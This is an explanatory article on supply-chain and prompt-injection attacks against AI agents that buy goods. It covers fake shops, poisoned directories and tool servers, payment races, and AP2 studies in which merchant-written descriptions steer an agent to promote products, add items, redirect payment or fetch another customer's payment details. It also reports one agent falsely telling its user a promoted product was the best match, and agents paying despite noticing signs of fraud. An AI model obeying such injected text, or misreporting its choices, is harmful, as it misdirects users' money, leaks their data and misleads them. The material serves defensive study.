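# Supply-chain attacks on AI agents that buy goods and services

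## What a buying agent depends on and where an attacker can enter

A supply-chain attack on an AI buying agent is an attempt to misdirect the agent's money or steal its payment credentials through a seller, service or piece of software the agent relies on. The attacker does not need access to the buyer's own computers. A buying agent is an AI system that can choose a seller, agree to a purchase and pay with little or no human approval of each step. It typically combines a large language model, a program trained on text to generate text, with software that lets the model search the web, fill in forms and send payments.

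Buying agents are new, so much of the evidence about attacks on them comes from laboratories. SecureWorld's *When Procurement Gets an AI Assist, Security Gets a New Attack Surface* (2026), a trade-press article, describes purchasing departments where agents gather prices and supplier records and have begun to carry out some sourcing steps themselves. Google, Coinbase, Stripe and others have published protocols that let agents pay, but as of early 2026 several were still drafts or had few users.

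### Levels of autonomy

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an April 2026 survey of agent security in commerce (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial work:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
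- Level 2, delegated: the agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review the results from time to time.
- Level 3, fully autonomous: people set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, where most of the concern about buying agents lies. At Level 0, a person still has to accept a bad recommendation before it leads to a purchase. A Level 1 agent that reorders the same paper from the same shop each month is a borderline case, because it pays by itself but hardly chooses. Their survey mainly covers blockchain payments and payments through software interfaces, and mostly omits traditional methods such as cards, so its conclusions about unrecoverable payments do not necessarily apply to an agent with a company card.

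### One purchase in five steps

Suppose a clinic's agent is allowed to spend up to $2,000 on 20 toner cartridges, and the best honest offer is $90 a cartridge, or $1,800 in total. The agent is at Level 2 because nobody at the clinic approves the individual purchase, but the office manager looks over the accounts at the end of the month.

| Step | What the agent does | Outside parties it relies on |
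|---|---|---|
| Find a seller | Searches for shops that stock the cartridge | Search engines, directories of sellers or of other agents |
| Compare offers | Reads prices, stock levels, compatibility and reviews | Sellers, who write their own listings; review sites; price feeds |
| Agree terms | Settles quantity, price, delivery date and returns | The seller or the seller's agent; whoever supplies the contract documents |
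| Pay | Releases $1,800 | The wallet or card provider, the payment processor, the settlement network |
| Check delivery | Compares the delivery record with the order | The carrier, the seller, sometimes a third party that certifies the delivery |

When a buying agent checks whether an order of toner has arrived, it sees only a record that somebody else has written. In the Agent Commerce Protocol of the blockchain platform Virtuals, for example, the buyer's money stays in escrow until a separate "evaluator" agent judges whether the seller has delivered. Mao and colleagues point out that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly operate it.

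A buying agent depends on other parties at every step. Its model often runs on another company's servers. Many of its abilities, such as sending email or paying, come from programs called tool servers, which it often reaches through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some agents send all their requests through a model router, which forwards each request to one of several model providers and returns the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore treats agent security as the shared responsibility of developers, deployers, outside hosts, tool providers and users.

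*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) makes a stricter assumption, which is sensible for security work. It treats payment processors, directories and settlement systems as trusted only for the particular statements that a protocol assigns to them. It assumes that the agent cannot be trusted to preserve the user's intent, since the agent may choose the wrong service, alter a detail or repeat a request.

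An attacker can enter the toner order through the suppliers. A fake shop might advertise the cartridges at $80 each, collect $1,600 for 20 and ship nothing. Or a real shop might word its listing so that the agent chooses a $99 cartridge over the $90 one. The clinic would then pay $1,980, which is $180 more than necessary but still within the spending limit.

An attacker can also enter through the contract. The goods and the price may be right while the terms include a monthly renewal, which commits the clinic to $21,600 a year for a purchase it meant to make once.

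At the payment step, an attacker can change the account that receives the money without changing the seller, the goods or the terms. The full $1,800 then goes to the wrong account, and the honest seller may be the first to notice because the payment never arrives.

The remaining entry point is a service provider that many buyers share: a directory, a tool server, a model router or a software library. An attacker who controls one can interfere with any of the five steps for every buyer who uses it. The attacker may also be able to copy the clinic's payment credentials and use them to buy things other than toner. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), catalogues 48 threats and places 13 in this area, including malicious tool servers, a substituted AI model and a corrupted directory. These counts don't measure how often such attacks occur.

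### What carries over from attacks on software

Attacks through shared software are older than AI agents. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes how a software supply-chain attack works. An intruder enters a vendor's network and plants malicious code in a product before the vendor sends it out, and the product then compromises the customers who receive it.

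GAO's main example is SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service put a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, into genuine Orion updates. SolarWinds distributed these updates from March to June 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an affected update and that the attackers compromised nine federal agencies.

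XZ Utils is a free compression library that many Linux systems depend on, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces how an attacker began contributing in October 2021, earned the role of co-maintainer, and in 2024 shipped releases containing a backdoor aimed at the software that administrators use to log in to remote machines. A Microsoft developer discovered it on 28 March 2024, partly by luck, after noticing that logins were using too much processor time.

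A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, component or service the target already relies on. This definition works better than GAO's narrower description, which does not quite fit the XZ attack because the attacker became a vendor instead of breaking into one.

Two features of these cases also apply to buying agents. One compromise can reach many victims, and ordinary caution does little to protect them because the harmful material comes from a source they have good reason to accept. For example, an office that promptly installed the compromised SolarWinds updates was following standard advice.

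Agents differ from conventional software first in how they acquire suppliers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in another survey labelled *SoK*, observe that developers of conventional software name its components before release, so somebody can inspect the list. An agent assembles part of its list while it works, often choosing components by how well their descriptions match the task. In their example, a travel-booking agent told to book a hotel in Berlin searches the web, finds a blog that promises a corporate discount, and downloads the software the blog recommends. The person who deployed the agent had never heard of the blog or the software.

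Models also sometimes generate names of software packages that do not exist. These names are predictable enough that an attacker can guess one, register it and wait for an agent to install the attacker's package.

Verified vendors can be compromised too, as SolarWinds was, so Yang and colleagues' survey draws its contrast a little too sharply when it gives conventional software a "verified vendor" as its source. Still, an agent that chooses suppliers on the fly does create an opening, and criminals have apparently used it. SecureWorld reports that in February 2026 a campaign called ClawHavoc placed hundreds of malicious "skills" (add-on abilities that an agent can load) in a public directory. They made up roughly 12% of its entries and stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. SecureWorld got this information at third hand, through the security firm Bitsight, so the 12% figure may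 not be exact.

An agent can also move money immediately, so a misdirected purchase may itself be the theft. The SolarWinds intruders, by contrast, had to get from the backdoor to something worth stealing. Under x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase started, a website answers a request with a price and payment instructions, and the agent can pay and repeat the request with no person involved. Whether the buyer can get the money back depends on the payment method.

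### Prompt injection

The most far-reaching difference is that an agent acts on ordinary language. An attacker may be able to manipulate a buying agent with only a sentence in a product listing, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to write working code.

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts on the writer's wishes instead of its user's. When the clinic's agent opens a shop's page, its software gives the model the page's text and the clinic's request as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the shop's text as information and train the model to give the clinic's request priority, but the model still has to read the listing to compare cartridges, and what it reads affects what it does. A listing could contain a line telling AI shoppers to disregard cheaper offers. A person would dismiss that line, or never see it if the shop used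 white text on a white background.

Researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection because the text comes from a third party, not the user. The attacker does not need access to the model, the agent's software or the clinic's network. Filters help to some extent, but Mao and colleagues note that a filter strict enough to catch malicious text in a financial agent's news feed may also remove a genuine headline about a market crash.

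*Security and Privacy Considerations* for AP2, a protocol meant to let AI agents spend money, assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Defence therefore relies on the checks around the model rather than on the model itself, and the effectiveness of those checks depends largely on the information available to them.

### Structural and model-dependent attacks

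Some attacks on buying agents do not involve persuading a model of anything. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) formally distinguishes these structural attacks from ones that depend on the model. An attack is structural if, for every language model the agent might run, the attacker has a way to carry it out that succeeds with probability 1. It is "semantic", or model-dependent, if its probability of success, Pr[A(P, L) = 1] for an attack A on a platform P, changes with the language model L.

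A structural attack on the clinic could target its payment software, which checks that a charge fits the $2,000 budget before recording the money as spent. A dishonest seller submits the $1,800 charge twice at the same instant. Both copies pass the check before the software records either, so the clinic pays $3,600. A more capable model would not prevent this, because the model plays no part in checking or recording charges.

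Louck measured a race of this kind in the laboratory. Double spending never happened when a single process handled the requests. With two processes, it happened in 30% of trials when the gap between check and record was a tenth of a millisecond, in 57% at two milliseconds, and in every trial when the requests coincided exactly. The race doesn't fit neatly into the definitions, because an attack that works 30% of the time on every model is neither certain nor model-dependent. Louck can count it as structural only by letting the attacker choose the timing.

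The listing with the line addressed to AI shoppers is an example of a model-dependent attack. One model follows the line and buys the $99 cartridge, while another treats it as advertising and buys the $90 one.

Real attacks can depend on both the platform and the model. In Louck's opening scenario, a directory entry for a payment service tells agents to send the money to the attacker's wallet. Louck counts this among 33 structural vulnerabilities that succeed "regardless of the deployed model", yet some of the models he tested refused to follow the entry's instructions. He resolves this by separating delivery from obedience. The platform delivered the poisoned entry to the agent every time, but the share of trials in which the agent obeyed ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model. Only the delivery is structural, so the count of 33 does not mean that every attack would end in theft.

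Whether a weakness counts as "structural" also depends on the platform's default settings. A list of permitted payment destinations would stop some of these attacks, but Louck says that none of the three platforms he studied imposes one by default. A buyer may therefore be able to fix a structural weakness by changing a setting, but not by replacing the model.

### How a failure spreads

Mao and colleagues mainly argue in their survey that attacks starting in one part of a buying agent tend to do their damage in another. They divide an agent system into layers, including reasoning, tools, custody of keys and money, settlement, identity and legal compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether compromising the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's own defences. After merging similar cases, they identified 12 such attack paths, four of which they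 consider the most immediate risks.

All four can happen to the toner order. Injected text in a listing can lead the agent to authorise a payment it should not make. A price-comparison tool can return false figures, so the agent picks the wrong seller even though its reasoning is sound. A payment tool can change the account number after the agent has chosen a suitable seller. A corrupted add-on can quietly alter transactions at any stage.

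The false price and the changed account number both come from a bad tool, but they require different defences. Checking prices against a second source would catch the false price but not the changed account number. Catching the changed account number requires comparing the payment that leaves the clinic with the purchase the agent decided on. The layer that completes the harm may be working correctly, as when a payment processor sends $1,800 to the account it was given.

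The survey is useful for mapping possible attack paths, but neither its count of 12 nor its ranking is a finding about frequency. It draws on 142 works. Database searches supplied 37, and the researchers added the other 105 by following references and picking out protocol documents, industry reports and similar material. That is defensible in so new a field, but it leaves a lot to their judgement. They call two of the 12 paths speculative in one passage and three in another. The published evidence table lists two works as direct support for the corrupted add-on, one of their four urgent cases. These limits don't undermine the idea that failures cross layers, which SolarWinds had already illustrated.

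### What a signature proves

Payment protocols for agents rely heavily on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If an attacker changes the price or the payee in a signed order, the check fails.

Now suppose a shop's listing falsely states that the $90 cartridge is out of stock. The agent orders the $99 one, and both the agent and the shop sign the order. Every check correctly passes, because the order accurately records the item, the price, the seller and the agent's approval, and does not include the false claim about stock. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports this result from experiments with AP2, whose signed purchase records cover what the agent bought but not why.

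XZ Utils had the same problem. Two days after the backdoor was discovered, the original maintainer explained in a notice carried by Openwall (2024) that the co-maintainer, under the name Jia Tan, had created and signed the files containing it. The signatures were genuine and showed that the files came from someone people had trusted. Yang and colleagues argue that verifiable evidence of a program's origin leaves a similar gap, since an attacker who has misled an agent can make it misuse a legitimate tool.

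AP2's security page offers two protections for an agent that prompt injection has steered to a bad product. One is the merchant's signature, which guarantees that the offer is the one the merchant made but doesn't help if the merchant is dishonest. The other is a constraint, a limit that a machine checks before payment, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. The clinic's $2,000 limit would stop an order for $2,400 but not the $1,980 order. A limit of $95 a cartridge would have stopped that order too, but to set it, someone at the clinic would have needed to know roughly what toner costs this month, which was part of what the agent was supposed to find out.

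## Fake shops and dishonest sellers

The fake toner shop in the clinic's example has real counterparts. In 2026 Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspicious websites, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the retailer Russell & Bromley. ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links to its sources. Some of those links led to fraudulent copies of the retailer's site offering discounts of up to 80%, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Ask Silver also found copies of the homeware chain Dunelm's site in ChatGPT's answers.

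The copies take payment for goods that never arrive. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a press release from a consumer protection body for England and Wales, reports that AI recommendations send them hundreds of visitors a day. That figure comes from Ask Silver's data, and the release doesn't include the number of visitors who paid.

### Why the copies were hard to spot

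Russell & Bromley went into administration on 21 January 2026, meaning outside insolvency specialists took control of the company. The clothing retailer Next bought the brand for £2.5 million, as Retail Gazette's *Next acquires Russell & Bromley in pre-pack administration deal* reported. Online sales paused before the transfer, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Next takes over Russell & Bromley brand, key London stores* (2026).

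A shopper who doubts a web address would normally compare it with the retailer's own. Vorniceanu (2026), presenting the views of payments consultant Chris Jones in the trade publication The Paypers, points out that the takeover left no standalone official site for a person or an AI system to check against. Nothing obvious contradicted an address that added "london" to the retailer's name. The 80% discount may also have looked less suspicious than usual, since a collapsed retailer has a good reason to clear its stock.

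Scammers can also impersonate retailers that are still in business. Dunelm was trading normally and had its own website. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* describes a similar case in which someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, where to buy clothes from the streetwear brand Stussy. Although the real site was online, Perplexity recommended a fake shop whose address put "us-" in front of the brand's name, and called it the official site.

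CBS News got the Stussy case from Podqi, a firm that monitors intellectual property infringement. Podqi found that more than 18% of the answers it collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website. That category is much wider than fake shops, so the share of answers that would have led a buyer to a scam is probably lower.

### How scammers get a page cited

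National Trading Standards attributes the Russell & Bromley result to poisoned training data, in which criminals plant documents on the web and a developer later trains a model on them. Ask Silver's spokeswoman said only that this was possible. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searches the web while it answers, so a scammer only needs a page that the search finds. OpenAI said it dealt with the problem by removing the sites from its search index, which would not have helped much if the model had learned the addresses in training.

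The methods for getting a fake shop into a search index are older than AI shopping. Help Net Security's *Fake online stores look real, rank high, and trap unsuspecting buyers* (2025) describes how scammers copy a real shop with a cloning tool, then publish blog posts, fake news articles and fake review pages that link to the copy. Some buy expired web addresses that once belonged to real businesses. One group hijacked over 1,000 legitimate websites and used them to redirect shoppers to more than 200 fake stores.

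Scammers can also buy advertisements. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) documents a fake shop that used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI and appeared in the top sponsored slot of a Google search for a television on wheels. According to Google's AI summary, ALDI did not sell one.

Scammers have apparently begun to write pages specifically for AI systems. Vorniceanu reports that the security firm Huntress confirmed this in March 2026, and an expert quoted by AARP, the American association for older people, calls it "AI content poisoning". Neither account shows how much this adds to ordinary search manipulation.

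### When the agent pays by itself

The people who followed ChatGPT's links to the fake Russell & Bromley sites still had to look at the shop and enter their own card details, which is Level 0 in Mao and colleagues' scheme. When a buying agent completes the purchase, the buyer loses the last chance to notice a wrong web address.

Most people don't yet want to let an agent make the final decision to buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Some companies have also pulled back. In March 2026, the company behind one large assistant scaled down checkout inside the chat window and sent buyers to the merchant's own checkout, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The evidence on agents that pay fake shops therefore comes mainly from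 tests.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes an early test, from 2025, of an AI agent shopping at a fake store. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart store from a single written request. It then opened the store in Comet, Perplexity's browser, which can click, type and shop for its user, and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch.

In the run that Guardio describes in detail, Comet found the watch, put it in the basket and filled in the saved address and card number without asking for confirmation. The purchase took seconds. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* notes that the logo and the web address were visibly wrong. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into the browser, raised no warning.

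Comet did not always pay. Guardio says that it ran the test "multiple times", and that Comet sometimes refused because something looked wrong and sometimes stopped to let the user finish the checkout. Guardio does not report the number of runs or how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that Comet could pay a crude fake shop but does not give an attack success rate.

Wu and colleagues' experiment is much better on this point. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, fake investment platforms and rental frauds, and hosted them locally so no real money could be lost. They built 53 legitimate sites the same way. They gave agents running on six models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final harmful step, such as confirming a payment.

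Agents were deceived in 11% of tasks when running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% on Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% on Kimi K3 and 35% on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash fell between the lowest and highest of these rates. These are 2026 models, but several are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so stronger models may be deceived less often.

When Wu and colleagues asked the same agents directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam, the agents recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams, so an inability to recognise scams was not the main problem. During a task, however, some agents noted a suspicious condition and went ahead anyway, treating the user's request as permission. One sent a $150 deposit to a private owner for a rental, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the price.

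The 11–35% range doesn't include the chance of reaching a scam site, because each trial began with the agent already on one. Every site also displayed at least one sign of fraud before the final step. The researchers added or completed that sign on about half the sites, because many real scams become obvious only when nothing arrives. An agent might do considerably worse on a well-made fake shop with no such sign.

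### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

A real seller can also lie about itself. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market, which Microsoft Research announced on 5 November 2025 (Microsoft Research, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Customers' AI agents searched for businesses, messaged them and paid, while businesses' AI agents answered questions and made offers.

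The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, in two trades: Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of each market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, V is what the order is worth to the customer (set at twice its average price), and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so that V is $22. A customer who pays $11 at a suitable restaurant gains $11. One who pays $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses the whole $9.

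To test manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself. They added false credentials such as invented awards, false signs of popularity such as made-up customer numbers and reviews, false warnings about competitors, and two prompt injections. The basic injection was disguised as a system instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one as an emergency notice that rival businesses were unsafe. The researchers measured the average number of payments the manipulative business received, out of a possible 3.

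| Customer's model | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none, whatever the tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Small; the manipulator typically received fewer than 1 payment out of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small, except that the stronger injection raised payments to 1.6 in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Large; injections often captured every payment, and ordinary persuasion also worked to some extent |
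| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large; injections often captured every payment, and false credentials and invented popularity also worked well |
| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because the model rarely managed to pay anyone |

These are model-dependent attacks in Louck's sense, and replacing the model would have stopped most of them. It would not have stopped the agents from usually accepting the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but their figures for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market show an advantage of only about 4.5 times (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third).

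Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time. In those conditions, a dishonest seller can win the sale without inventing awards by replying before other sellers, which is easy if it doesn't have to check its stock.

When the researchers raised the number of search results in the restaurant market from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A scammer who fills a directory with dozens of poor offers might therefore reduce customers' gains somewhat even if no agent picks the worst offers, though the researchers did not test this.

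The simulation stopped at payment, so no seller could take the money and disappear. It measured whether sellers win orders by lying, but not how much buyers lose to fraud. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial models it tested, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. *BazaarBench* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.5, but it simulates a second-hand market between individuals, so its results aren't directly comparable.

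AI shoppers probably still prefer early options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of how sellers influence AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards whatever came first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents choose, requires a model to pass a check for this bias before the rest of its choices count as preferences. A buyer can work around much of the bias without a better model by having ordinary software collect several offers and shuffle them before the model sees any.

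### Checking the seller before the order

The most reliable defence against a fake shop is an approved-supplier list. Someone at the clinic checks three toner shops once, and the agent may buy only from them. The fake shop at $80 a cartridge then gets no order, however convincing it looks. AP2 can carry such a list as a constraint, so prompt injection can't override it.

The list of approved sellers has to record exact web addresses and payment accounts, because a name alone would match a copy of the shop as well as the original. Someone also has to keep the list up to date. A firm that approved Russell & Bromley in 2025 would have had an outdated entry by February 2026, and whoever updated it would have seen the same search results as everyone else. The list also doesn't protect against an approved seller who starts to cheat.

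If the agent may buy from sellers outside the list, it needs a way to check them. National Trading Standards advises people to look for misspellings, extra characters and unusual endings in a web address, and for details of the registered company. An agent could do both in a second. But to check an address, it needs a known correct one to compare it with, and a scammer can buy an expired address that has a long and respectable history.

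A company register can confirm that a company exists, but a fake shop can copy a real company's name and number. Street addresses are also unreliable. Scripps News' *How AI is helping scammers fool online shoppers with fake stores* reports that investigators from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, visited the Kansas City address on a pet supplement seller's website and found that other tenants in the building had never heard of the business.

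Blocklists of known scam sites are worth using, but they are slow. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. A scammer who can build a shop from one written request can replace it well within that time.

Wu and colleagues found that agents recognise most scams when asked directly. At almost no cost, the software could also ask a second model whether a new seller's site is a scam before each payment. Honest shops would lose some orders, because the models wrongly called between 0% and 9% of legitimate sites scams. The researchers didn't test this check, but when they added a one-sentence warning to the task, agents fell for fewer scams and completed fewer legitimate purchases.

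### Who verifies the seller

A payment network could check each shop once for all buyers. According to Vorniceanu, Visa's Agentic Directory lists merchants that Visa has verified as legitimate, and agents that use Visa's infrastructure will not buy from a merchant outside it. This should stop such an agent from paying an unlisted clone. It presumably would not have stopped Comet, which typed a saved card number into an ordinary checkout form.

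A listing in Visa's directory is different from a good result on its companion tool, Agent Score, which rates whether a merchant's website can handle purchases by agents. A fake shop could score very well. Similar tools from other companies have the same limit. *Get In, Decide, Prove* found that they mostly examine a site's code, its protocol files and whether automated visitors can access it.

In Vorniceanu's article, Jones mainly complains that the industry has put its effort into the wrong side of the sale. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all built ways for a shop to confirm that an agent is genuine and has a customer's consent, but there is almost no equivalent way for an agent to confirm that a shop is genuine. This seems a fair description of what the card networks have announced.

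An agent buying on its own exercises some judgement about a seller. The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests avoided the harmful step in 65% to 89% of tasks, though that is a poor record for software that can spend a company's money. Card payments provide another check. A shop that accepts cards normally needs an acquirer, the bank or payment company that processes cards on its behalf, and acquirers must examine a merchant's website before taking it on. Some fake shops avoid this check by never charging the card. They collect the number and use it elsewhere.

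The industry replies that platforms vet merchants when they join. Marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay check a seller's identity and business registration, and PayPal has automatically made millions of merchants available to AI shopping services because they were already members. Jones accepts that this is the most practical protection for now. An agent that buys only from platform merchants would have avoided the Russell & Bromley copies, which had not joined any platform and only needed to appear in a search.

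The reply doesn't cover agents that shop on the open web, and checking sellers when they join gives only weak evidence of what they will do later. Help Net Security describes scammers who take over old product listings on Amazon and put new content in them. Jones suggests that acquirers may have to review merchants continually instead of once.

### Honest new sellers and first orders

All these checks favour established sellers. Suppose an honest new toner shop charges $85 a cartridge. Like a fake shop, it has a recent web address, few reviews and an unusually low price. If the clinic's agent avoids both, the clinic pays $1,800 instead of $1,700 and the new shop has no way to build a track record. Joining a platform would help the shop, but somebody has to pay for the platform's expensive vetting.

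A limit on first orders is a reasonable compromise. The clinic could let its agent spend up to $200 with any new seller and order more only after the goods arrive. A fake shop charging $80 would then get $160 for two cartridges instead of $1,600 for twenty, and an honest new seller would still get a chance to deliver. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* goes further, advising consumers to set firm spending limits and approve every purchase personally. That is sensible for a household, but a clinic that buys hundreds of items a month would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

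Limits on first orders only work if the seller receives a payment and not a reusable card number. A patient scammer can also get past them by buying two real cartridges at $90 each, selling them for $160 at a $20 loss, then collecting $1,440 for the remaining eighteen and disappearing. Raising the limit gradually over several deliveries would make this less profitable, but it would also keep the honest shop on small orders for longer.

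## Product descriptions that change what the agent buys

A clinic can restrict its agent to approved shops, but the agent still has to read those shops' product descriptions. Even a seller that has passed every identity check writes its own descriptions, and the agent relies on them to compare cartridges. The most detailed tests of dishonest descriptions concern AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. All of them used invented shops, products and customers, so none involved a theft from a real buyer.

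### The roles in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It is passing further work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its sign-in standards. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, puts the order together and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the goods and signs the offer.
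- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment, after checking that the payment details it received are meant for this order.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and collects their approval.

One company can play several of these roles. The shopping agent will normally run on a language model, but the trusted surface must not. Ordinary code must perform every check the specification requires, so that the same order always gets the same result.

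AP2 uses two mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these items. The payment mandate proves to the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the offer the merchant signed, so if anyone later changes an item or a price, the hash no longer matches. UCP is a companion standard that covers the shopping steps around the payment. *AP2 Mandates*, part of its documentation, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

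### Buying with the user present or absent

Suppose the clinic's office manager stays at her desk while the agent buys toner. *Beyond the Mandate* sets out the sequence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent puts together an order with the shop for 20 cartridges at $90.
2. The shop signs the order, at a total of $1,800.
3. The agent asks the wallet which payment methods the manager has, and picks one.
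4. The trusted surface shows her the order and the payment. She approves both, which creates the two signed mandates.
5. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for the card number.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, and its processor takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager wants to go home, she approves a set of limits instead of an order. She signs "open" mandates that contain these limits and can also list acceptable products. Each one includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. Once the shop has signed an order, the agent writes "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. The wallet and the shop each receive the open and closed versions together and check that the order falls within the manager's limits.

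AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two safeguards for purchases made while the user is away. Before the user leaves, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. A merchant who is unsure what the user wants, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product, can bring the user back to confirm.

### Two versions and two sets of names

Much of the writing about AP2 still uses the names from version 0.1, which had three mandates called intent, cart and payment.

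| Version 0.1 | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate: what the user wants, largely in free text | Open checkout and open payment mandates | Contain limits that code can check, and apply only when the user is absent |
| Cart mandate: the final items and price | Closed checkout mandate | The user approves it if present; the agent signs it if the user is absent |
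| Payment mandate: permission to pay for that cart | Closed payment mandate | Same job, but the agent can sign it within the user's limits |

Accounts of the older names also disagree about who signs the cart. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) say the user signs it, whereas Louck and colleagues say the merchant does. Version 0.2 removes the ambiguity by having the merchant sign the offer and the user or agent authorise the mandate that refers to it. Louck and colleagues tested version 0.2 of the software but mostly describe it in version 0.1's vocabulary.

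### The first attacks on AP2

Debi and Zhu's January 2026 study was the first published attempt to attack AP2 with prompt injection. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to find basketball shoes.

In the first attack, called Branded Whisper, a dishonest merchant added text to the description of one pair of shoes, claiming a brand partnership and telling the agent to rank that pair first. The agent did so, even though the user wanted shoes for outdoor use and other pairs suited that better. It justified the ranking by falsely telling the user that the pair was the best match.

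In the second attack, Vault Whisper, a dishonest customer entered instructions while the system was confirming their identity, and the agent in charge of payment details returned another customer's data.

These results showed that the attacks were possible but gave little evidence of how often they would work. The study used one shopping task, one model and one example of each attack. Debi and Zhu suggested defences but didn't test any. Louck and colleagues put the number of trials at ten and add that the study had no benign baseline, meaning no runs without an attack. That last criticism seems a little harsh, since Debi and Zhu first ran the agent on honest listings and found that it put outdoor shoes at the top. A more important limit is that the first attack only changed a ranking. The user still had to choose from the list, so the purchase might not have changed.

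### Three attacks through one description

In a September 2026 study, Louck and colleagues track the attack up to the signed order. They assume that the user, the wallet and the payment processor are honest, and that the shopping agent isn't deliberately working against its user. The merchant has passed the marketplace's identity check but can write anything in its product names and descriptions. It can't change the user's request, the model or the wallet's responses. The researchers ran Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 with 51 fictional customers.

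In their version of Vault Whisper, the dishonest text comes from the merchant instead of the customer. The merchant writes a product description instructing the agent, on a pretext such as compliance, to look up a second customer's payment methods along with its own user's. This can work because the sample wallet looks up whichever email address the agent supplies. A toner shop could use the attack to make the clinic's agent fetch the payment details of a dental practice that uses the same wallet provider. The agent gets back a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not a full card number. The researchers counted the attack as successful at that point and did not try to charge the card.

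The Branded Whisper attack covers five ways to interfere with an order: promoting a product, demoting a competitor's, raising a price, adding an item nobody requested, and redirecting the payment to another merchant. In the toner purchase, the shop might display 20 cartridges at $90 while its product description gets the agent to add a $60 cleaning kit. The resulting order would have valid signatures even though it doesn't match what the shop displayed.

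The third attack, Selection Whisper, puts a false claim in the product description rather than instructions to the agent, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a more expensive one has replaced it. The agent then recommends the more expensive product at its displayed price.

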